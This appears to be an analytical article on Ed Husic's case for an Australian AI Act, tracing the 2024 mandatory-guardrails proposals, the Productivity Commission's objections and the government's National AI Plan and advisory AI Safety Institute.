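# Ed Husic's case for an Australian AI Act after he left cabinet

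## The law Husic proposed as minister and his first calls from the backbench

Ed Husic is a Labor member of the Australian House of Representatives who served as Minister for Industry and Science from 1 June 2022 to 12 May 2025. As minister, he proposed binding rules for artificial intelligence systems that could seriously harm people. He has since argued, as a backbencher without a ministerial post, that Australia should put such rules into an AI Act, a single statute covering AI across the whole economy. His party governs the country, and Parliament had not passed such an Act by December 2026.

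Labor's factions, the organised groupings inside the party, share out ministerial posts. ABC News (2026) reported that Husic lost his post in a factional deal after the May 2025 election. The trade journalist James Riley wrote in *Ed Husic* that Husic blamed the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, whom he called a "factional assassin". Husic also thought his criticism of the war in Gaza had counted against him.

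### The September 2024 proposals paper

Husic's department began consulting on AI rules in 2023, some months after the release of ChatGPT. By January 2024 the government had concluded that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm. The detailed proposal came that September, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). Its diagnosis was that Australian law mostly places duties on the businesses that use an AI system ("deployers") and few on the businesses that build one ("developers"), and that it mostly acts after the damage. The department wanted duties that would apply earlier, and it called them mandatory guardrails. Anyone developing or deploying high-risk AI would have to:

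1. set up and publish an accountability process, with clear responsibility for following the rules;
2. run a process for finding and reducing risks;
3. secure the system, and check the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that a person can oversee the system and step in;
6. tell people when AI is making decisions about them, when they are dealing with an AI, and when AI has generated what they are looking at;
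7. give people whom the system harms a way to complain or contest the outcome;
8. share information about data, models and risks with the other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance;
10. complete a conformity assessment, meaning a check before release that certifies compliance with the guardrails.

The last of these is less strict than it sounds, because a regulator, an outside assessor or the developer itself could carry out the assessment.

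The department proposed to judge most AI by its use. An organisation would consider whether a given use could harm someone's rights, health, safety or legal position, or harm groups of people, the economy, the environment or the rule of law. It would then weigh how severe, widespread and likely the harm was. A CV scanner that decides whether someone suits a job would count as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not. The European Union and Canada had drawn up lists of high-risk uses instead, and the department worried that a list would cover harmless software. A drawback of the department's approach is that the organisation that would bear the duties would be the first to judge whether its use was high-risk. The department asked for views on whether a list would give more certainty.

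A test based on use does not suit general-purpose AI, because a model such as the one behind a chatbot can serve many purposes, and nobody can foresee them all. The department therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model. Developers would have to attack their own models in testing to look for dangerous capabilities. A company training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have to disclose the training run to the government. This part of the plan was still fairly tentative. In its consultation questions, the department asked whether the rules should cover all general-purpose models, only those above some threshold of computation (10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, for instance), or only those selected by a scientific panel.

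### An AI hiring tool under the three legal routes

The department also left open whether to impose the guardrails by amending existing laws one by one, passing framework legislation, or passing an AI Act. It did not work a single example through all three options, but its rules are specific enough to make this possible. A hiring tool is a good example because, in a well-known case, Amazon had abandoned a recruiting program that favoured men over women.

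Suppose a software company builds a tool that reads CVs and classifies each applicant as suitable or unsuitable, and a supermarket chain licenses it. The software company, as the developer, would have to check its training data, test the tool for accuracy and fairness, design it so that a person can oversee it, explain its limitations to the supermarket, keep technical records and complete the conformity assessment. The supermarket, as the deployer, would have to make named staff responsible for the tool and train them to interpret its output. It would have to tell applicants that AI was being used to evaluate them, and give rejected applicants a way to complain. It would also have to watch for new problems and report them to the software company. If the supermarket retrained the tool on its own hiring records, someone would have to assess the tool again.

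The choice of law does not change this list. It determines which of the duties anyone actually owes.

If Parliament amended existing laws, it would write the guardrails into each relevant statute separately. For the hiring tool, those might be the Privacy Act, the Fair Work Act and the discrimination statutes, which would mean dealing with the privacy regulator, the Fair Work Ombudsman and the Australian Human Rights Commission. The supermarket already answers to these bodies as an employer, so new duties would apply to it fairly easily, though perhaps in several slightly different versions. The software company is harder to cover because it isn't hiring anyone. The department warned that duties owed before a product reaches the market could be added only to regimes that already allow for them, such as the one for medicines and medical devices. Employment and privacy law work differently,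 so the testing and conformity assessment duties might not bind the company that built the tool, even though they are the duties most likely to reveal bias before the tool rejects anyone.

Under framework legislation, one statute would define high-risk AI and the guardrails, and a CV scanner would be high-risk under every law that adopted the definition. The statute's provisions would take effect only once Parliament had amended another law to refer to them, and that law's regulator would enforce them with that law's penalties. If Parliament amended the Privacy Act first and left employment law for later, the supermarket might have to tell applicants about the tool without having to give them a new complaints process. The software company would be covered only where the amended law already applied to it.

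An AI Act would bind both companies directly. The software company could not put the tool on the market without a conformity assessment, and the supermarket would have to give applicants notice and a way to complain. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce these duties. Discrimination law would still apply, so a woman whom the tool rejected because of her sex could use the existing complaint process. Where a sector's own law already met the Act's standard, that law would take precedence. The department borrowed this idea from a Canadian bill, then before parliament, that left AI in medical devices to existing law.

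The department did not name a preferred option, but it expected that amending laws one at a time would worsen the existing gaps. It thought that careful drafting could limit duplication, the main danger of an AI Act, though setting up or choosing a regulator would still take money and time. The privacy regulator, known as the OAIC, would have had to work alongside a new AI regulator and disagreed about the duplication. It broadly supported the guardrails but thought that a new regulator could cause overlap and confusion, and it preferred the framework approach. The consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October, and the lawyers Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, counted 275 published submissions by 17 October.

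### The Senate committee and the Coalition dissent

Meanwhile, a parliamentary inquiry was examining the same question. Labor's Tony Sheldon chaired the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), and David Shoebridge of the Greens was his deputy. In November 2024 the committee supported an AI Act. The first recommendation in the Australian Senate's *Final report* (2024) was for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses, in line with the department's Option 3.

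The committee also wanted more certainty about scope than the department had offered. It recommended keeping the principles but adding an open-ended list of high-risk uses that explicitly included general-purpose models. It wanted AI that affects people's rights at work to be clearly classed as high-risk.

Two senators from the opposition Liberal–National Coalition, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. In *Dissenting report*, they wrote that they did "not necessarily oppose" an AI Act, but they regarded it as a last resort, for gaps that amendments to existing law could not fill. Their main reason was that productivity growth was close to zero and they thought an AI Act would inevitably hold business back. They cited submissions in which the financial services and digital industries pointed out how much law already applied to AI. They also rejected the recommendation on workplace AI because,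 they argued, not every use of AI by people at work is dangerous.

Senators McGrath and Reynolds also called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace", and quoted its admission that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm before it occurred. Their position is therefore closer to the committee's than the word "dissent" suggests. Their test would rule out an AI Act if amended laws could apply to the developer of a hiring tool before the tool went on sale, but it might well be met if the department was right that such laws often could not. The senators did not address the department's point, although their argument probably depends on it.

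The government did not reply to the committee until April 2026, when it kept established laws as the foundation of its approach (Australian Government, 2026).

### What Husic had promised, and what he asked for after losing office

As minister, Husic committed to less than his later reputation might suggest. In his *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, which launched the proposals, he was definite that the guardrails should be mandatory. He wanted a person to be able to take over from an AI system, and people to have a way to appeal against its decisions. His "simple example" of high-risk AI was its use in hiring, because AI hiring systems had discriminated by race, gender and age.

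Husic said the government would choose the form of the law after the consultation, and he listed updated legislation, framework legislation and an AI Act as possibilities. When a journalist asked when the guardrails would be in place and whether they would apply to overseas companies, he gave no date and did not answer the second question. Asked about fines, he said there had to be "some sort of enforceable framework" and left the rest to the consultation. Businesses received only a voluntary standard that day, which they could start using at once. He justified it with survey figures showing that about 80 per cent of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI, while less than a third were following best practice.

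ABC News has since described Husic's plan as guardrails within a standalone act. He may well have favoured that by the time he left office, but it was not his public position at the launch. In January 2025 he said the guardrails were in their final stages. No bill followed, and he lost the portfolio in May.

In his first major interview after the demotion, on the ABC television program *Insiders* that same month, Husic said that Labor needed to "burn through the timidity that has shackled us in the first term". He was talking about economic growth driven by technology, not directly about AI regulation, and Riley's account of the interview contains no call for an AI Act. Husic did say that he was probably the person in government best versed in AI, and that he had been talking about it well before ChatGPT.

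Riley criticised the record behind that claim. In his view, Husic's office had spent its first two years on quantum computing, then turned to regulating AI while neglecting the country's capacity to build it, and had left Australia far behind comparable economies. He thought poor management of the portfolio had made it easier to demote Husic. Whether or not Riley's criticism was fair, Husic had held the portfolio for almost three years and was presumably responsible for some of the first term's timidity on AI.

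Husic called for an AI Act at the AI Summit of the *Australian Financial Review* (AFR), a business newspaper, in Sydney on Tuesday 3 June 2025. The date fits a summit-related article on AI and jobs that the AFR published the day before (Australian Financial Review, 2025). "We should at least have our own AI Act," Husic told the audience, according to Information Age's *Ayres urges Australia to lean in to AI*. He described the existing rules as a "Swiss cheese landscape" and said an umbrella statute would encourage people to think ahead about risks and be open about them. Without something "solid and uniform", he feared, "we'll be making it up as we go along". He also made a commercial case, which Riley summarised in *News Wrap* as the view that AI would succeed in the Australian economy only if the public had confidence in it.

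Husic now wanted the AI Act, one of three legal options he had presented nine months earlier without choosing between them. Part of the reason for the change may be that ministers must defend the cabinet's collective position, while backbenchers are freer to state their own. The gaps he compared to holes in Swiss cheese were ones his department had already described in 2024. He thought an Act should come in that term of government but did not know whether it would.

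He also blamed "hard heads" in the Treasury, the government's economic ministry. InnovationAus, the trade publication that Riley edits, reported that he accused them of limiting Australia's technology development, which is a broader charge than blocking an AI Act. The same report noted that Husic's own two-year consultation had yet to produce anything enforceable.

Husic's successor, Tim Ayres, had opened the summit by video from Perth. In *Keynote to the AFR AI Summit*, Ayres said he wanted to build on Husic's work and would "regulate where we must", but he did not promise a statute. That Friday, in *Interview with Sally Sara, Radio National Breakfast*, Sara asked him whether he could guarantee an AI Act within the term, and he gave no guarantee. He said that getting the framework right would take time, that some laws might have to change, and that he also wanted existing regulators to become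 better at dealing with AI. This position was much closer to amending existing laws than to the Act Husic had asked for on Tuesday.

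## August 2025: Husic and the Productivity Commission on AI-specific law

Two months after the AFR summit, Husic again called for an AI Act. Within a day or two, the Productivity Commission, the Australian Government's independent economic research and advisory body, advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails. *Productivity Commission says government must pause plan for 'mandatory guardrails' on AI* (Evans, 2025) gives two dates for Husic's statement: Monday 4 August in a photo caption, and two days before the Commission's report, which would be Sunday, in the text. The Commission released the report late in the evening of Tuesday 5 August (Dawson, 2025), so Husic spoke first on either date. His answer to the Commission's line of argument appeared in *The Age* on Monday 11 August.

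Treasurer Jim Chalmers had asked the Commission the previous December to find reforms that would raise productivity. AI regulation was one of several subjects in its interim report. The Commission had already addressed the subject in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), its submission to Husic's consultation.

### The Commission's case for waiting

In the interim version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), commissioners Stephen King and Julie Abramson started from the view that few of AI's risks are wholly new. People faked images and manipulated public opinion long before AI made both much easier. If so, lawmakers should ask how much AI adds to the risk of a known harm, and look first at the laws that already cover it.

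The Commission proposed that regulators begin with gap analyses, reviews of where existing law fails to cover harms that AI can cause. Each regulator would look at how people in its field use AI or soon will, whether those uses increase the risk of serious harm, who could reduce that risk, and whether current law is adequate. Where a regulator found a gap, the government would try to close it with guidance, better enforcement or an amendment. If none of these worked, Parliament could pass a new law, preferably a technology-neutral one that applies to the harm whatever tool a person uses. The Commission's example was the 2024 offence of sharing sexual images of people without their consent, which covers real photographs as well as deepfakes. A law specifically about AI would be the last resort, for cases where no technology-neutral rule was feasible. The Commission said work on the guardrails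 should stop until agencies had completed the gap analyses and the government had acted on them.

The Commission thought the guardrails described reasonable risk management and were useful as voluntary guidance, especially to small businesses. It objected to making them compulsory for every high-risk use, including uses that other laws already controlled, and for general-purpose models above some technical threshold, which could include ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its main example was medical devices. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates them, had compared the guardrails with its own rules and found close parallels for all ten. A company selling an AI-based device would therefore have to prove the same things twice, and patients would be no safer.

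This objection is fair to raise against a badly drafted Act, but less so against the one Husic's department had outlined, in which a sector's own law would take precedence wherever it already met the Act's standard. Medical devices are also unusual in being checked before sale. Employment law requires no such checks, so a company that builds a CV scanner would not be repeating any under the Act.

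The Commission also disputed the department's claim that guardrails would give business certainty. It expected new rules to make the law less certain, at least at first, because they might overlap with existing ones and need testing in court. It quoted businesses on the harm uncertainty was already doing. The Australian Information Industry Association, which preferred to rely on existing law, described a "wait-and-see" effect on investment. The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know the timetable for the guardrails, the definition of high-risk settings and who in the supply chain would carry the legal risk. An Act might have settled these questions, which a pause with no end date would have left open.

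### What the $116 billion measures

The Commission estimated that AI would probably add more than $116 billion to Australia's economy and raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over ten years. It based these figures on AI's expected effect on multifactor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Published estimates of that effect range from 0.5% to 13% over a decade. The Commission started from one of the lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and revised two of its assumptions.

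| | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected (the product of the two rows above) | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in the affected activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain across the whole economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The 70% is the average of two rates the Commission assumed. Half of AI adoption would involve systems built for a single firm, which would be profitable in 50% of cases as computing became cheaper, and half would involve ready-made products, which would be profitable in 90%. The Commission kept Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain, that AI saves 21.5% of the labour in an affected task, but assumed that in half of cases AI would also save equipment and office space. Dividing the resulting 2.3% by labour's 53% share of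 national income gives the 4.3%.

Most of the increase over Acemoglu's 0.53% comes from the assumed adoption rate, which alone would lift his figure to about 1.6%. The Commission made its own assumption about the split between custom and ready-made systems, and acknowledged considerable uncertainty about the whole estimate.

Australia's GDP in 2023–24 was $2.67 trillion, and 4.3% of that is roughly $116 billion, so the $116 billion is how much higher a single year's output would be once the gains had arrived. It is not a total for the decade, though "over the next decade" suggests one. Evans reported that labour productivity had grown by about 0.9% a year over the past 20 years. Spread evenly over the decade, the Commission's 4.3% would add a little over 0.4 points a year to that, a large increase.

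King warned that economy-wide AI rules could make Australia "fall behind the curve", and news reports put the $116 billion figure next to the warning. That figure is an estimate of what AI is worth. The Commission did not estimate how much of it the guardrails would cost, and acknowledged in an appendix that it had been unable to estimate the effects of AI reforms directly and was offering AI's total value as a benchmark. The report gives no grounds for judging whether a law would put businesses off one in ten of the expected uses of AI or one in a hundred. On the Commission's own arithmetic, the first would cost nearly $12 billion a year in output and the second a little over $1 billion.

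The Commission's closest evidence concerns the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). After the EU adopted it, investment in European technology ventures fell by 24% relative to the United States, and the number of new apps entering the market halved. These effects are large, but the GDPR applies to far more businesses than duties on high-risk AI would. The Commission also accepted that consistent regulation can build trust in AI and make businesses more willing to invest in it, which is close to the commercial case Husic had made in June. So it isn't clear whether a well-designed Act would reduce or increase AI adoption.

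### Husic's "Whac-A-Mole" argument

Husic's reply appeared in Sakkal (2025), *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation*, which reported that four government sources, two of them ministers, said Labor was moving away from new AI laws. Ayres was working on a lighter model that would rely mostly on existing laws. Husic said it took "exceptionally confident logic" to argue that a technology likely to reach every corner of the economy did not need an economy-wide approach. Nearly two years of consultation had persuaded him that "a solid framework up front" for high risks was better than a "Whac-A-Mole regulatory approach" that dealt with each problem as it arose. He expected the latter to need course corrections later.

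The weaker half of Husic's argument is that AI reaches every corner of the economy. Computers did too, and Australia managed without a dedicated computer law. Consumer and privacy law already apply across most industries, and the Commission could reasonably call that an economy-wide approach.

The Whac-A-Mole argument is better because it includes a prediction that the same fault will turn up in one law after another. There is some evidence for this. The TGA's review found that the definition of "manufacturer" in its legislation might need amending to deal with AI. A Treasury review of consumer law, which the Commission discussed in its final report, found a similar problem with the same word, because several businesses may have contributed to an AI product. But amending a definition is a small change, and the TGA considered its law "largely appropriate".

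In August 2025, it was also less certain how well existing law covered AI than the Commission's confidence might suggest. King said that amending current rules could address "many" of the risks. But of the gap analyses the Commission listed, only those by the health department and the TGA were complete and public, and both concerned health, where regulation is unusually thorough. The Treasury had not yet published its consumer law review and work on copyright was continuing, so for most of the economy the claim was still a prediction.

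The hiring tool is an example of what such a forecast can miss. Discrimination law covers biased hiring, but only after a rejected applicant suspects bias and complains. The company that built the tool may have had no duty to test it first.

The Commission made its own Whac-A-Mole argument, which it set out more fully in the final report. It argued that a law about one technology leaves a loophole for anyone who causes the same harm by other means, and becomes outdated when the next technology arrives. Husic expected lawmakers to have to fix one statute after another, while the Commission expected them to have to fix the law again for each new generation of technology. Each is probably right about a different kind of rule. A ban on sharing intimate images without consent works better if it doesn't mention AI, but it is hard to see how Parliament could require developers to test their models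 before release without defining "model".

### Objections from Labor and the reach of Australian law

Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a Labor senator who had researched the use of AI to diagnose disease before entering parliament, told Sakkal that she was "trenchantly opposed" to Husic's model. She thought it would hinder a local AI industry and deprive the country of wealth, and she asked why Australia would pass an AI-specific Act before it had an industry to regulate.

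Her objection is strongest against the plan for general-purpose models. If the department had covered all of them, the guardrails would have applied even to an Australian start-up's first model. Ananda-Rajah's own example was Maincode, a local company building an alternative to ChatGPT, but she wanted it to have access to copyrighted training material, which is a separate question from an AI Act. Maincode's head, Dave Lemphers, disagreed with her about access and said the copyright change the Commission had raised was wrong.

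Other opponents, whom Sakkal did not name, argued that an Act would achieve little because no major AI company is in Australia's jurisdiction. Husic had not settled this point when he launched the guardrails, but the objection is weaker than it seems. The Commission itself later pointed out that every imported model of car must meet Australian design rules, so a foreign carmaker has to comply to sell there. An Act could also put duties on Australian businesses that use foreign AI, as the guardrails would have done.

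Software is harder to stop at the border than a car, and a developer with no Australian office could ignore a fine or withdraw its product. But existing consumer and privacy laws face the same difficulty with these companies, so it is a weak reason to prefer them. The Commission's own, more practical argument was that Australia should be a "regulation taker" and keep its rules consistent with those overseas, because it imports most of its AI and wants to export what it makes.

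### The unions and the research institutes

Trade unions also wanted an AI Act, but some of their demands went beyond Husic's guardrails. Information Age reported that the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) called for protection against job losses, and according to Sakkal it demanded a law to bar AI from businesses that could not reach an agreement with their workers. The guardrails would not have given employees this veto. techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption* reported that the ACTU accused the Commission of swallowing the technology companies' arguments "hook, line and sinker". The ACTU's assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, told Accounting Times that the report offered "absolutely nothing" to working people who wanted the benefits of AI along with protection from its misuse. The Commission said that awards and enterprise agreements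 already oblige employers to consult staff about major changes. Employers said this was enough for AI, but unions disagreed.

The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) made a criticism closer to Husic's. UTS's *Australia can adopt a third way on artificial intelligence* (2025) compares the debate to an episode of the comedy *Yes Minister* in which senior officials all agree that more women should hold top jobs, but each explains why it can't happen in his own department. The comparison fits a plan that would have each regulator review its own field. The institute's *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report* argued that proportionate regulation supports productivity, and a summary by UTS (2025) warned of "the worst of all worlds", in which Australia adopted more AI, gained little productivity and left the harms unaddressed.

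The institute proposed a quick, high-level gap analysis to guide changes to existing law while work on the guardrails continued. The Commission later replied that if guardrails were designed before the gap analyses were finished, it could not be clear how they would fit with other laws. That is true of the 2024 draft, but it doesn't follow that the work had to stop. The TGA had mapped its review to the guardrails while both were under way, and the Commission presented that review as a model for other agencies.

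The Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian AI research organisation, questioned the Commission's method. It agreed that the method could work for traditional technologies and some forms of AI, but said advanced AI was different because it is general-purpose and its capabilities develop unpredictably. This is a problem for a gap analysis, which starts from the ways people use AI now or are likely to use it soon. The department had given much the same reason for extending its guardrails to general-purpose models.

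### The roundtable and the final report

Ministers had not settled on a position before the economic roundtable that Chalmers convened in late August. The Guardian's *Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI* contrasted the low-intervention approach of Andrew Leigh, the productivity minister, with that of Ayres, who still spoke of legislation as a possibility. Chalmers said in Treasury's *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, 7.30, ABC* (2025) that he wanted a middle path between those who would "let AI rip" and those who pretended they could turn back the clock. He had also called this course consistent with the Commission's report.

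After the roundtable, Chalmers said the government would make AI a "national priority" and review the gaps in AI regulation before considering a separate AI Act. This was the order the Commission had wanted, and Husic received no commitment that an Act would follow the review. Riley thought the dispute within Labor had been postponed, and observed that the review seemed to continue the regulatory analysis Husic had led for two years.

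The Commission completed its final report on 10 December and, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*, released it on 19 December. By then the government had published its National AI Plan, which relied on existing laws, and there was no guardrails process left to pause. The final version of the Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) therefore does not separately recommend a pause. It still puts gap analyses first and AI-specific law last, and it now names the guardrails and the EU's AI Act among the last-resort measures.

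The Commission also relaxed its test slightly. In August it would have considered AI-specific law only where technology-neutral rules were not feasible. In December it added cases where such rules were feasible but "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm". That would help Husic's case if, for instance, discrimination law punished the use of biased hiring tools without preventing it. The Commission now also accepted that AI could make it harder to determine who is legally responsible for a harm, partly because nobody may be able to show how an opaque model caused it. It thought the guardrails might solve some of these problems but were too rigid as a general solution.

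It also raised a new objection, that the guardrails regulate processes such as testing and record-keeping and so do not directly prevent harm. This seems overstated, since testing a hiring tool for bias before release is a fairly direct way to prevent biased hiring.

The Commission found no consensus on AI-specific law among the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Jurisdictions with no AI-specific law in place produced 49% of the group's GDP, and those that had passed a broad one produced 35%. But most members, 23 of the 38, had passed broad laws, 22 of them as members of the EU.

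The Commission kept its estimate of $116 billion but added that even a multifactor productivity gain of 0.5%, at the bottom of the published range, would be worth about $26 billion. It also gave more evidence on the GDPR, including a 1.9 percentage point fall in the profits of data-intensive European firms, and noted that most of this evidence was short-term. It still had no estimate of what the guardrails or an AI Act would have cost.

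## The government's decision against an AI Act and Husic's criticism of it

Ayres named the government's new direction on Monday 18 August 2025, just before the economic roundtable, at TechLeaders, a conference for technology journalists. His speech, *Address to the TechLeaders 2025 conference* (Ayres, 2025), compared AI with the steam engine and the printing press and listed the opportunities it offered, but the text did not name the new direction or mention legislation. When journalists questioned him, he said, "We will develop an Australian approach that's in the national interest," according to *Senator Tim Ayres promises 'resilience' as Australia shapes AI path* (Watson, 2025). He also said Australia would not simply follow Europe or the United States.

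This did not rule out an AI Act. In Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025), Ayres said the government would take its time and that regulation needed "precision and the capacity to meet individual harms". That description fits a series of targeted laws better than one economy-wide statute. A day earlier, Greens senator David Shoebridge, who had been deputy chair of the Senate inquiry, told the same conference it was "shameful" that Husic's project had been "binned". Ayres replied that he hadn't read the comments.

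### An AI Safety Institute that advises

In late November 2025, Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced an AI Safety Institute, a team inside Ayres's department that would test AI models and advise the rest of government. The announcement came shortly before the National AI Plan, in which the government was to state its position on regulation. In a brief later released under freedom of information law, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) called the Institute "a key element" of that position.

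Charlton said at the announcement that Australia had committed to an AI safety institute at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 (Ayres, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). Husic was the minister then, and his department published the guardrails paper a few months later. So the government had once planned for both an institute and binding rules, but it kept only the institute.

The government gave the Institute the job of studying "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how a company built it, and "downstream" harms, which happen to people when someone uses it. With the hiring tool, bias in the training data would be upstream and a wrongly rejected applicant downstream. The Institute would pass on what it learned to ministers and regulators.

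The Institute's powers were less clear at first. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton promised it the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds like enforcement. The union official Joseph Mitchell seems to have expected something similar. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* reported his view that the Institute would be important in holding technology companies accountable. In *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30*, Ferguson asked Ayres whether the Institute would have powers or only advise, and he first talked about building capability carefully. When she asked again, he said that "right now it's going to advise" and that it was the job of departments and regulators to act. By April 2026 the Australian Government was explicit that the Institute "will not be a regulator".

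The Institute can therefore test a model, conclude that it is dangerous and warn the regulator responsible. It can't fine the developer or stop the release, and the functions the government listed don't include a power to make a company hand over a model for testing. The guardrails would have required developers to test their models.

Ayres and Charlton's *National AI Plan* put the cost of establishing the Institute at $29.9 million. The later Australian Government figure was $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, or about $7.5 million a year, followed by $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, argued that this was far too little in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations. She wrote that Britain's equivalent receives 16 times as much and that its resources had won it early access to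 new models, an opportunity Australia did not have. Those models included Anthropic's Mythos, which she regarded as a major threat to companies' cyber security. If Chaney is right, an institute can achieve a good deal without legal powers, provided that companies think its tests are worth having, but that may be difficult on $7.5 million a year.

### What the National AI Plan relied on

The government published the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) on 2 December 2025. The main consequence, which MLex reported the same day in *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025), was that Australia would not get standalone AI laws. In the plan's foreword, Ayres and Charlton promised regulation that recognised how fast the technology was changing. Most of the plan is about investment, skills and adoption, and the safety chapter, *Keep Australians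 safe*, comes last.

Instead of the guardrails, the government relied mainly on existing laws. Each regulator would keep handling AI harms in its own field and report gaps in the law to the Institute. The government pointed to the Treasury's consumer law review, which had found that people buying AI products had the same protections as people buying anything else and that the law needed only minor clarifications. It also cited enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act and the criminal offence covering sexual deepfakes. It was working on changes to privacy law and considering others on "nudify" apps and algorithmic bias. It offered businesses voluntary guidance with six "essential practices". The government wrote that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if these measures proved inadequate.

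The plan changed very little for the hiring tool, and the software company gained no new duty to test its product before selling it. One relevant change was already coming from the government's first term. The Australian Government noted that, from 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what personal information they use for them. A supermarket that lets software reject applicants would probably have to disclose this, but a statement in a privacy policy is much weaker than the direct notice and complaints process in the guardrails.

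The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision a "major reversal". Henry Fraser, a law lecturer at the Queensland University of Technology, objected that the government had given "almost no explanation" for it, although its own consultation had found existing law inadequate. Fraser has a point. When Ferguson asked Ayres on *7.30* what had persuaded him that Australia could do without European-style controls, he called the plan "the safest option". When she said the government hadn't thought so before, he replied that it had worked through "a process" and was watching other governments. He described how the government reached its decision, not why. His examples of AI's dangers were deepfake pornography and scams, in which people misuse AI to do things the law already forbids. Husic's department had been at least as worried about harm from ordinary use, such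 as when a buyer uses a badly tested product as intended.

Charlton gave a clearer reason in a May 2026 speech, summarised in MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). He said there was no single AI regulator because the technology would be part of "every single part of our economy". Husic had argued from the same premise in August 2025 that Australia needed an economy-wide law. The two conclusions are compatible, since one statute can set common duties while many regulators enforce them. The framework legislation in the 2024 proposals paper would have worked roughly this way.

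The Australian Government replied to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the committee had recommended dedicated legislation. It responded by theme, so it did not explicitly accept or reject that recommendation. It agreed that "a comprehensive regulatory approach is essential" and listed existing laws, from privacy to workplace safety. The committee had also wanted AI that affects workers' rights classed as high-risk. In response, the government pointed to reviews of employment law and continuing talks with unions and employers.

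### Husic on investment, "Australian values" and jobs

By early 2026, companies were competing to build data centres in Australia, which prompted Husic's next proposal. On 25 February, Mizen (2026) reported in *Husic*, an AFR article, that the former minister wanted foreign AI companies to give Australian businesses privileged access to their technology as a condition of investment approval. He also wanted public money for local AI development. He thought that, amid what he called a data-centre "frenzy", the government risked losing sight of what Australian industry and universities would gain.

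This was industry policy and would not have made any AI system safer. But it is relevant to Riley's criticism that Husic had neglected local AI capacity, and to the objection that the big developers were outside Australia's jurisdiction. The government can withhold approval for a data centre or attach conditions to it, which gives it some leverage over companies that want to build one in Australia. That leverage is limited because a company selling a chatbot from California needs no such approval, and one that dislikes the conditions can build in another country.

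Ayres later asked for something milder, saying new data centres should provide "real access to compute power" for researchers, charities and start-ups. He cited a commitment Anthropic had made in its memorandum of understanding with the government. ABC News pointed out that the memorandum isn't binding.

In March the government published its expectations of data-centre developers. Ayres presented them as a way to speed up projects that matched national priorities, including jobs, skills and local benefits. *Is Labor Trusting Big Tech Too Much?*, an ABC analysis (Armstrong, 2026), quotes Husic's response. He said that wanting overseas AI models to "bake in Australian values" was "a terrific rhetorical sweetener", but that without legal force it "simply melts in the heat of big tech obstinacy".

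Husic was concerned with the behaviour of AI models, which the expectations hardly address. Clayton Utz's note *Great expectations* concluded that they appeared to cover the infrastructure and not the models running on it. The expectations have some force for data centres, because a developer that meets them can get priority for approval. The government had offered no comparable reward or penalty for the models. Ayres and Charlton had said in November that the Institute would help ensure that AI development "aligns with Australia's values", but it is an advisory body and cannot enforce this. Husic's complaint is therefore fair, but it applies better to the Institute than to the document that prompted it.

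Husic also gave an interview about AI and jobs to the radio program Nights with John Stanley that month. In its published description, the program contrasted the National AI Plan with what it called his "hard" regulatory stance, but it did not attribute any statement about regulation to him.

### Whether the government "blinked" in the face of Trump

Husic made his most serious accusation in June 2026, on the ABC's investigative program *Four Corners*. "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump," he said, according to ABC News. Trump and Elon Musk were already attacking Australia over its social media laws, and Americans close to the administration had attacked the eSafety Commissioner, who enforces them. Husic said the government "figured we'd duck that fight". He called the result a "180-degree turn" towards a "hands-off approach", and warned that big AI companies would try to push past any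 data, privacy, copyright or tax law that got in their way.

Ayres denied that the Trump administration had anything to do with the decision. He cited the law restricting under-16s' access to social media as evidence that Labor would regulate large technology companies when necessary.

That law is limited evidence for either man's position because both can use it. Parliament passed it in November 2024, before Trump returned to office, so it doesn't show that the government would have started a new dispute with him. But the government let the restrictions take effect in December 2025 despite the American criticism, in the same month that it published the plan. It might have been willing to defend a second law against Washington, or it might equally have decided that one such dispute was enough, as Husic alleged.

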